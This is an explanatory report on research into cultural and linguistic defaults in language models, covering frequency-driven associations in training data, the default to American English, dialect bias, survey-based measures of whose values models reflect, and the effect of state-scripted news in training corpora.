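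A model that lacks a fact still has to assign probability to possible answers. Kalai and colleagues analyze this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should give a false date for at least about 20% of them. Their proof doesn't cover which wrong answer the model will give. For dishes, clothes and names, more common items are the obvious candidates.

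### How frequent items displace rare ones

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this displacement "knowledge overshadowing". It occurs when one condition in a request dominates the answer at the expense of another. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". The country influenced the answer far more than the word "singer" did.

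The group then measured the effect under controlled conditions. For *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), they trained models from scratch on artificial statements that came in pairs. Both statements in a pair shared most of their tokens but differed in one part and therefore had different answers. One kind of statement was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers counted how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was right. This rate R followed

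R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises the error rate as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Every statement in the training data was correct, so the errors came from the imbalance and not from false text.

Errors also increased when the distinguishing part was a smaller fraction of the sentence, which is a problem for requests where a single word such as "Korean" carries all the cultural information. Larger models made more of these errors, even though another experiment found that they store rare facts better. That experiment tested whether a fact is in the model, while this one tested whether a more common fact overrides it. The artificial data was also tiny compared with real pretraining data, so the effect of model size may not carry over.

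*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training corpus mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, small models tended to choose whichever name they had seen more often. When the researchers selected text so that countries appeared about equally often, this preference became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the practice comparisons they had added to the text.

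The open model OLMo-2 32B showed a similar pattern at its earliest available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens. Relative frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine tasks, so the model was not simply using frequency as a reasonable clue to size. With more training, it learned to make many of the comparisons correctly.

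A model initially favors the more common name, but it can lose this preference if it is large enough and sees enough relevant text. In the small models, some of the preference lasted to the end of training, and accuracy was still higher when the right answer was the more common name. The evidence that frequency causes the preference comes only from these small models. Selecting text to balance the countries also changes its topics, which may account for some of the difference.

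### Tracing dishes and clothes to the corpus

Li and colleagues' study of food and clothing offers a test of this mechanism on a real corpus. They had OLMo-7B describe neighbours from 110 cultures and collected 300 completions per culture for food and 300 for clothing, using "he", "she" and "my neighbor" in equal numbers. A second model extracted the dishes and garments. Li and colleagues then applied MEMOED, their method for deciding whether Dolma contains enough evidence to link an item to a culture.

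MEMOED first looks for documents that could have taught the link. A page that lists sixty national cuisines says little about any one of them, so the method gives each document a signal-to-noise ratio for the culture in question:

log₂(mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

A page that mentions India eight times and other cultures twice scores 2 for India. Equal numbers give 0, and half as many mentions of India as of other cultures give −1. A document that scores at least 0 counts as supporting evidence if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text the model processes at once. If the score is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. Documents with lower scores don't count.

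MEMOED then calculates a contribution score by dividing the number of supporting documents by the number that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention a dish and 300 of them support a link with India, India's score is 0.3. MEMOED compares the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced that dish, and calls a culture's link to it memorised if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average (a z-score of at least 2.6). Biryani passes this test for India, but roast turkey doesn't pass for any culture. When the model produced an item for only a handful of cultures, MEMOED instead picks the culture with the highest score, provided that score is above 1/110.

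By this test, 46% of the 2,370 different foods and 26% of the 1,002 different garments had a memorised link to some culture. These percentages count each item once, however often the model produced it, and the results are very different when every response is counted.

| Type of association | Example | Share of food responses | Share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | T-shirt, for most cultures | 79.2% | 91.1% |
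| Cross-culture | Kimono, for Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak | Robe, as a looser version of kimono | about 5% | 3.1% |
| Memorised | Miso soup, for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Diffuse items are ones that the model produced for at least 55 of the 110 cultures but that have no strong link to any of them. There were only 98 such foods and 110 such garments, but the model repeated them constantly. A Korean neighbour in a T-shirt is believable, so a reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to object.

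Cross-culture items, like a kimono in text about Korea, have a memorised link to a different culture, in this case Japan. The researchers suspected that pages mentioning both cultures encourage such mix-ups, and examined the topics of those pages. Pages mentioning Japan, South Korea and kimonos were mostly about fashion, art and traditional clothing, while those mentioning Iran, Saudi Arabia and the hijab were mostly about women, religion and politics.

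To find weak associations, the researchers had an instruction-tuned version of OLMo define each memorised item. It might define a kimono as a kind of robe with a wrapped front. If the original model had described somebody wearing a robe, the researchers matched "robe" to that definition and treated the robe as a generalisation from the kimono. They also traced some items, such as a black T-shirt, to diffuse items.

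### How closely the associations follow frequency

The more often Dolma mentions a culture, the more memorised items the model tends to produce for it. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model had at least one memorised food for 97 of the cultures but a memorised garment for only 45. Memorised foods made up about 42% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

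The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often those items tended to appear in output about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. Output about cultures with fewer food documents tended to include more food from other cultures (−0.52), but there was almost no such relation for clothing (−0.10). Weak associations did not match any of the frequency patterns tested.

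Diffuse items were much more common in Dolma than memorised ones, by a factor of at least 1,000 for almost every garment. That factor is an average of ratios, so a few extremely rare memorised garments can make it very large. Diffuse items that were more frequent also appeared for more cultures, with correlations of around 0.5. With plain document counts instead of the ratios, the correlation for food was 0.36. Frequency matters here, but it leaves much of the variation between common items unexplained.

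### Does the account hold up?

Changing the temperature to 0.75 or 1.25, or the number of candidate tokens from 50 to 20 or 80, gave largely the same items. Lowering the z-score threshold to 2 left the correlations almost unchanged. When 257 people born in eight of the countries judged whether items were typical of their culture, their agreement with MEMOED was good for clothing (0.85, where 1 is perfect) and moderate for food (0.67). Some disagreement is reasonable, because the corpus can link business suits with Japan even if people don't think of them as Japanese.

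Individual labels are less reliable. Suppose the model names a dish for 30 cultures and the evidence is split evenly among four of them. Each of the four then has a z-score of 2.55, just short of the 2.6 threshold, so the dish counts as memorised for none. For a dish named for only six or seven cultures, no score can reach the threshold, even if all the evidence concerns a single country. This affects shared traditions most. MEMOED treats biryani as an Indian dish that the model also assigns to Pakistan, although people in Pakistan eat plenty of it. The cross-culture responses therefore mix real mistakes, like the Korean kimono, with correct answers that more documents link to another country.

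The correlation between how often a culture appears in the data and how many of its items count as memorised is also partly a result of the method. An item can count as memorised only if enough documents mention it alongside the culture, and a rarely mentioned culture has fewer documents that could qualify. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the model had learned every culture equally well.

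MEMOED alone cannot show that frequency in Dolma caused the model's answers, because nobody altered Dolma to see whether the answers changed. Countries that Dolma mentions often may differ in other ways, such as how much their own people write in English. The controlled experiments on overshadowing make a causal effect plausible, but they used artificial statements and simple comparisons rather than text about dinners. MEMOED's results also come from one fairly small, older model and two topics. A newer version of OLMo-7B gave similar correlations, but that test covered only ten cultures. The researchers chose them from among those with the most and the fewest different items, which tends to make a correlation look stronger.

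All the sampling tests also kept some cut-off on unlikely tokens. The model may have given a few of the missing local dishes some probability, but too little to pass the cut-off, as in the dinner example.

The frequency account fits the United States worst. It appears in Dolma more often than almost any other country, yet about 96% of the clothing responses for Americans were diffuse and only 3% were memorised. One possible reason is that pages about American clothes mention jeans and T-shirts, which the model also assigns to other cultures. MEMOED is designed to find items that set a culture apart, so it would classify these clothes as generic even for Americans.

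## Why do models write American English unless told otherwise?

Researchers have traced the default to American English further through the making of a model than any other default. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, by Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei, compares American English with British English, partly because reference works document the differences thoroughly. British English is also the source of the conventions that schools, courts and newspapers inherited in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries.

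### Counting "color" and "colour"

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British words. In 1,538 pairs the spelling differs, like "traveler" and "traveller", and the other 275 are different words for the same thing, like "flashlight" and "torch". American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora they examined.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
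|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Dolma (mixed sources, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| RedPajama (mixed sources, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |

The spelling counts are more reliable than the vocabulary counts, because Americans also use words like "torch" and "flat", with other meanings. The spelling counts still slightly overstate the share of American English, since some British publishers, including Oxford University Press, prefer "organize" to "organise". Neither problem is large enough to reverse American English's three-to-one lead.

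Post-training data also leans towards American English. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million uses of words from their list in 21 public datasets, and 76.17% were American. The share was highest, at 86.86%, in their safety-preference category, which contains only one dataset. That doesn't show that raters favoured American spelling, because the count includes the responses they rejected.

Models wrote much of this material, which may be one way the American default passes from one generation of models to the next. WizardLM Evol-Instruct, a set of model-written instructions and answers, is the most American of the 21 datasets at 89.72%. Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote, is the least American at 65.29%. But the pattern is weak, since volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, which are 83.08% American.

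### Scoring a phrase

Word lists miss differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". To catch them, Nayeem and Rafiei built DIALIGN, a score based on how often short phrases appear in American and British books. The program cuts a text into every run of two to five words. It drops runs that contain a name or consist entirely of very common words, then looks up the rest in Google Books. For each run g it computes

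LR(g) = log₂(frequency of g in American books ÷ frequency of g in British books)

For example, given "at the weekend", the program drops "at the" and keeps "the weekend" and the full phrase. If the full phrase were eight times as frequent in British books as in American ones (an invented figure), the ratio would be 1/8 and LR would be −3, where a negative sign means British. The program multiplies the size of LR by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. Here the weight is (8 − 1)/(8 + 1), or 0.78, so British English gets 2.33 points.

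Suppose "the weekend" alone is slightly more common in American books than in British ones, by 5 to 4. Its LR is 0.32 and its weight is 0.11, so American English gets 0.04 points. British English still has about 98% of the points, so DIALIGN labels the phrase British. Runs that include a word from the list of pairs count one and a half times as much.

DIALIGN correctly labelled 93.18% of 1,500 test passages as American or British, with 750 taken from HuffPost's US news and 750 from the BBC's England pages. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled roughly 10% of the BBC passages American and roughly 4% of the HuffPost passages British, so it erred towards American. The test used one outlet per country, so differences in house style may have helped. DIALIGN also has only two labels, so it has to classify text from Mumbai or Sydney as American or British.

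### The tokeniser and the probabilities

Tokenisers build their tokens from frequent strings of letters, so common words tend to become single tokens while rarer ones split into pieces. GPT-4's tokeniser uses an average of 2.73 tokens for the American spellings on the list and 2.86 for the British ones. The gap is wider for vocabulary, at 2.27 against 2.64. Eight of the nine tokenisers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested favoured American spellings, and all nine favoured American vocabulary. Some of the spelling gap may reflect length, as "colour", "travelling" and "programme" have more letters than their American counterparts.

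An extra tenth of a token makes almost no difference to a user. It is more interesting that developers inherit these choices. Even the tokeniser of the British-made StableLM-2 splits every American and British word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

To measure the models' preference, Nayeem and Rafiei put the British and American spellings of words into plain sentences such as "The word is colour." They kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, then compared the average loss per token. The British version had the higher loss in all ten models (one base and one post-trained model from each of five families).

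In the base models, the gap ranged from 0.19 (Llama) to 0.30 (Falcon3), which makes the American version of a five-token sentence about 2.6 to 4.5 times as probable as the British one. This is roughly what models that match their corpora would produce, since American spellings outnumber British ones by 3.4 to 1 in Dolma. However, the American spelling was more probable in every pair, which is odd because the corpora are fairly evenly split on words like "catalog" and "catalogue". A few exceptions would have been natural unless the equal-length rule happened to remove them.

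The gap was larger after post-training in all five model families. It rose only slightly in Ministral, from 0.213 to 0.234, but almost doubled in StableLM, from 0.210 to 0.400. The American lean in post-training data could explain the increase, but post-training may also just strengthen whatever preference a model already had. Nobody has retrained these models on balanced data to test these explanations.

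### What the models write, and what a request changes

For the last stage, Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 factual search questions from Natural Questions and 300 conversational ones from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They removed any question containing a word from their list, asked for 50-word answers, and set the temperature to 0. Each model answered once in "English" and once in "British English (en-GB)". The table shows, for seven of the models, the share of answers that DIALIGN labelled American.

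| Model | Search questions: English | Search questions: British English | Reddit questions: English | Reddit questions: British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 51% | 75% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Falcon3-7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
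| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The developer's country makes little difference, as models from China, the United Arab Emirates and Britain default to American English about as much as those from the United States. Asking for British English worked much better with the large models than with the small ones, and usually better on the Reddit questions. Under that request, answers of more than 150 words were more American (61%) than answers of up to 50 words (47%). But the small models exceeded the length limit most, so the difference may reflect which models wrote the long answers rather than a gradual drift back to American usage.

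A 50-word answer may well include no word from the list, in which case DIALIGN's label depends on phrases that lean slightly one way. The 45% figure for GPT-4o's British answers is therefore not the share that contained American spellings. The default figures are close to those for the corpora, where DIALIGN labelled 72–80% of sampled documents American, so on this measure the models reproduce the American majority without exaggerating it. The experiment is good evidence that the default weakens on request and persists to some degree, but it is weak evidence of how often a model asked for British English still writes "color".

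Grammar may account for some of the American English that persists. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) used recent models to convert American conversations into other Englishes. The models handled spelling and vocabulary well but kept returning to grammar that is acceptable in American English, even under explicit instructions, until the researchers applied grammatical rules one at a time.

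### Replies to Indian, Nigerian and African American writers

British English has the support of dictionaries, publishers and a national broadcaster. Varieties with less institutional support do worse. In an early test for *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties and counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety appeared in the messages and in the replies.

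| Variety | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
|---|---|
| American | 78% |
| British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| African American Language | 3% |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure overstates how much British English the replies kept, because eight of the nine British features that remained are also correct in American English. British spelling occurred in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies, and for Indian English it fell from 59% to 9%. Among the eight less prestigious varieties, those from more populous countries kept more of their features. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may explain this, though population is only a rough proxy for the amount of text.

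Speakers of each variety then rated the replies. They rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than replies to American and British messages, and 9% worse for comprehension of the message. They also rated these replies about 10% more respectful. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of these gaps may come from differences between the raters. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style, its ratings for stereotyping got worse. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension of the messages than GPT-3.5's, but more stereotyping.

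Models can get a variety of English wrong when asked to imitate it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) describes a test in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is roughly like using Cockney when asked for formal British prose.

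Newer models still have trouble recognising varieties of English. In a test by Oh and colleagues, 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, labelled conversations in nine varieties. The best models were right about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in only 33% of cases and labelled it American in 31%. The models also tended to label Philippine English as American, and Indian, Irish and Scottish English as British. The conversations were synthetic, so accuracy on real users' messages could differ.

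Some of the conversion errors suggest that models fill gaps in their knowledge with British English. The models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

Wording a question in another variety of English can also lower the quality of the answer. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 7–20 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when researchers reworded questions into Singaporean English or African American Language. That range covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the loss because rewording can't improve answers that were already right. Across all questions, the average drop was smaller.

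The problem also affects commercial products. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave lower-quality replies to prompts in several minority dialects, and that typing errors made this worse. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), prompts with weaker organisation or a narrower vocabulary tend to get replies with the same weaknesses. A less fluent writer may therefore get a poorer answer as well as American spelling.

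Such differences could arise in preference training, which often relies on a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices and then scores new responses. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on responses in White Mainstream English and on versions that a program had converted into African American Language. All 17 matched the human choices less often on the converted text, by four percentage points on average, and gave it lower scores.

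The scores differed on pairs of texts that people wrote, where six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream version and nine favoured African American Language. The low scores may therefore have had more to do with awkward conversion than with the dialect.

### Is a standard form a problem?

A fair objection is that written services need some standard, and that nobody misunderstands "color". Many speakers of other varieties also don't want a chatbot to imitate them. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025), 498 speakers of African American Language answered hard questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated assistants. Participants trusted the assistant that used standard American English slightly more, accepted its suggestions slightly more often, and preferred it overall. Some said the assistant that used African American Language sounded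 like a joke.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable view of the imitation itself. Black American annotators judged model-written continuations of real speech about as authentic as the originals and did not find them mocking. In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, respondents tended to want mainstream English in formal settings and a choice elsewhere. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues went further, advising that models leave up to 90% of a dialect's catalogued grammatical features out of their replies.

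This weakens any argument that losing dialect features is harmful in itself. A Jamaican user may be happy with a reply in standard English, provided the model understood the question. But it doesn't justify making American English the standard everywhere. Americans' preference for standard American English is not evidence that a teacher in Lagos, who may be marking pupils down for "color", wants the same.

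The more serious problems are that models misunderstand some users' English and that those users have to work to avoid being misunderstood. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that when models serve some people worse than others, those people have a reason to "digitally code switch" by rewriting their questions in standard English to get a decent answer.

Readers can also do social harm when they judge natural writing by one country's habits. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and had used them long before chatbots. A Guardian article had traced the word to African workers who helped to train the models. Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in Malaysia, Hong Kong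 and India, and less frequent in Nigeria and Ghana. This is evidence against the African explanation, but it isn't decisive because the article's claim was about business English and the corpus contains news.

Spelling is the least important part of an American default. A tenant in Leeds could get an answer that spells "neighbour" correctly but recommends calling 911. Nayeem and Rafiei measured spelling, vocabulary and, through DIALIGN, phrasing, but not which country's institutions an answer describes or which readers it is written for. DIALIGN also discards phrases that name organisations or places. Oh and colleagues deliberately kept the content of their conversations the same across varieties. A British English setting could therefore score well on every test described here and still give the tenant the wrong emergency number.

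## Whose culture does an answer assume when the question names none?

A wrong emergency number is easy to spot because each country has a correct one. Questions such as how much respect a boss deserves, or whether an adult son owes his parents money, have no correct answer to check against, so researchers find out whose culture the answers assume by comparing them with what people in different countries say.

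Most of this research gives a model multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and measures which respondents' answers are most similar to the model's. The alternative is to have the model complete a sentence such as "For the wedding, my grandmother cooked". Over many runs, the dishes it picks suggest where it places the wedding. This is closer to how people use models, but someone must decide which culture each dish belongs to, which is hard for a shared dish like biryani. The dinner and clothing prompts that Li and colleagues used are of this type, but they named the culture, so they can't show what a model assumes when none is named.

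### From survey answers to a distance

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early survey test in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave one of the company's chat models 2,556 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it.

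Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the formula for two sets of shares, p and q:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p‖m) = sum over options of p_i × log(p_i ÷ m_i)

Here m is the midpoint between the two sets, and KL measures how far each set departs from it. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares that don't overlap.

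One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we assume for simplicity that all the remaining answers were for democracy, the midpoint between the model and the Americans is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The KL divergence from this midpoint is 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. The average of the two is 0.206, and its square root is 0.45. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55. The same steps give 0.22 for Russia.

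The model is closer to the Americans, but two in five Americans chose an answer that the model almost never gives. The United States can therefore rank high even if the model doesn't answer like Americans, because other countries may be even further away.

Across all the questions, the answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Most of the pretraining text was in English and most of the human raters were North American, so either could explain the similarity. Durmus and colleagues were surprised that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which is weak evidence that the similarity comes from pretraining.

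### The cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people. Political scientists use the answers to these questions to place countries on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

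Tao and colleagues told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as "an average human being", and measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was very close to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5 was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 was close to Australia, New Zealand and Iceland.

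So a model that writes American English by default doesn't necessarily express American values. On these questions, the older GPT models' answers were closer to those of northern Europeans than to those of Americans, perhaps because Americans are more religious.

All five models leaned towards self-expression. Tao and colleagues suggested that the English prompts, the skewed training text or the values of OpenAI's American staff might explain this. The models differed more on the secular axis. GPT-3.5 was much more secular than GPT-3, and the group suspected that this was because OpenAI had added human feedback to its training between the two models.

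### How much depends on the wording

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test on twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Ten of them answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half. GPT-4o landed close to where Tao and colleagues had placed it. Different researchers have therefore found the same lean in a wider range of models, although the self-expressive half is broad and also includes countries such as Uruguay.

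The exact positions are much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question under 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in phrases such as "a typical person". A change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, more than half of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ended up about three units apart, even though they come from the same company.

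To judge whether a question can tell models apart at all, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. This is a serious problem for claims that one company's model is more secular than another's, but less so for the claim that models in general are far from Jordan. If every model gave the same Scandinavian answer, the differences between models would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous, but the shared lean would still be clear. The changes of tone also tended to push models further towards secular and self-expressive values.

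Refusals also distort the test. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, refused to answer the one on national pride. These questions are among those that separate cultures most. As developers train models to avoid giving opinions on these subjects, the map will be usable for fewer of them.

### Current models

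In the most recent test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) changed the task and had four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5) estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer. They averaged ten estimates per question and compared them with surveys from 40 countries. Their version of the map has a smaller scale, on which the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

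When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result, depending on the model. Guessing the centre of the map every time would have given a smaller average error of about 0.40. So the generic population these models describe is not a world average, though the distance alone doesn't show in which direction it differs. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24, but every model except Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression.

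Current models evidently encode a lot of information about how values differ between countries but, as with the school calendar in Melbourne, they need a cue to use it.

A lack of text does not explain the remaining errors well. The estimates were most accurate for Iran, and four of the five least accurate were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Most of these four have plenty of web text in their own languages.

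### Why another language may not bring another perspective

A model's answers stayed closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans even when Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. One question was whether a government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said it should, but the model's answer to the Turkish version favored free speech as a fundamental human right.

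Newer models do little better. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages. They measured how much closer each kind of prompt brought the models' answers to those of people interviewed in that language or country, compared with a baseline prompt in English that named no country. With the baseline prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's was 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. No prompt could close the gap completely, because the model had to pick one option even where people are divided. In the table, a positive number means a closer match, and the prompts that name a country were also in the local language.

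| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. The answers changed by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 on the same scale, but not toward the answers of people who speak the language. This may reconcile these results with *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), which found that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English.

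The text in a language need not come from people who speak it at home. Some of it is translated and keeps the original's assumptions. Even in a widely used language, much of the text may be about other places. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a study by Naous and others that tested models in Arabic by substituting names and other cultural items in sentences. The models favoured Western items, even when they were trained only on Arabic. English text can't have directly caused this preference in the Arabic-only models, so Arabic web text must be part of the explanation.

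Most models learn from many languages at once, and what they learn from English can carry over to the rest. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of government media in training data, cites earlier work in which English acts as an "internal pivot language". This means that a model handles a question in Turkish partly through internal representations that are closest to English. The paper also cites evidence that some of a model's weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages, so the sharing is incomplete. How much of the Western lean carries over to other languages in this way is an open question.

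A language can also be too broad a cue to the user's culture. A question in Arabic could come from Morocco or Jordan, and Spanish is spoken across most of a continent.

Building a model for one language doesn't guarantee better predictions of its speakers' answers either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a model designed for Arabic, on predicting answers from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Jais did worse than its own English baseline, while all four general models improved on theirs. But Jais is small, so this result is weak evidence of how a large model trained mostly on Arabic would do.

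### When the main source in a language is a government

The prompt's language matters a great deal on some subjects. Waight and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026) studied politics, where one publisher may supply much of the training text.

The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news items. Most were newspaper articles printed from scripts written by the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made largely from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution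 named.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The wording had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked the official ones would miss most of it. But a match doesn't always mean endorsement, since a foreign newspaper that quotes a script to criticise it could also match.

To test whether such text changes a model, the group continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether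 China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect, and the comparison with other news on the same events suggests the script itself matters. Among other languages, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also the order of how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. A model that worked entirely through English would not show this pattern.

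The experiment is the best causal evidence in this area, but its conditions were more extreme than those of normal training. The model was trained on the scripted articles last, with no other text mixed in, whereas in a commercial model's training data such articles are scattered among trillions of tokens.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated news and completed between 3% and 10% of them, so they had probably seen the text. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about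 half the time. Results were similar for several models on questions that real users had typed.

The last step covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in that language, compared with English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the local-language answers were more critical. The pattern was the same when the team used Chinese or Spanish as the comparison. When they repeated the test on 2026 models, with 38 countries, the correlation with press freedom was −0.89.

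A correlation between countries can have other causes. People who fear punishment may avoid criticising the government online, which would make the text more favourable to it even without scripted articles. That would still be an effect of state control, but a search for copied wording could not detect it.

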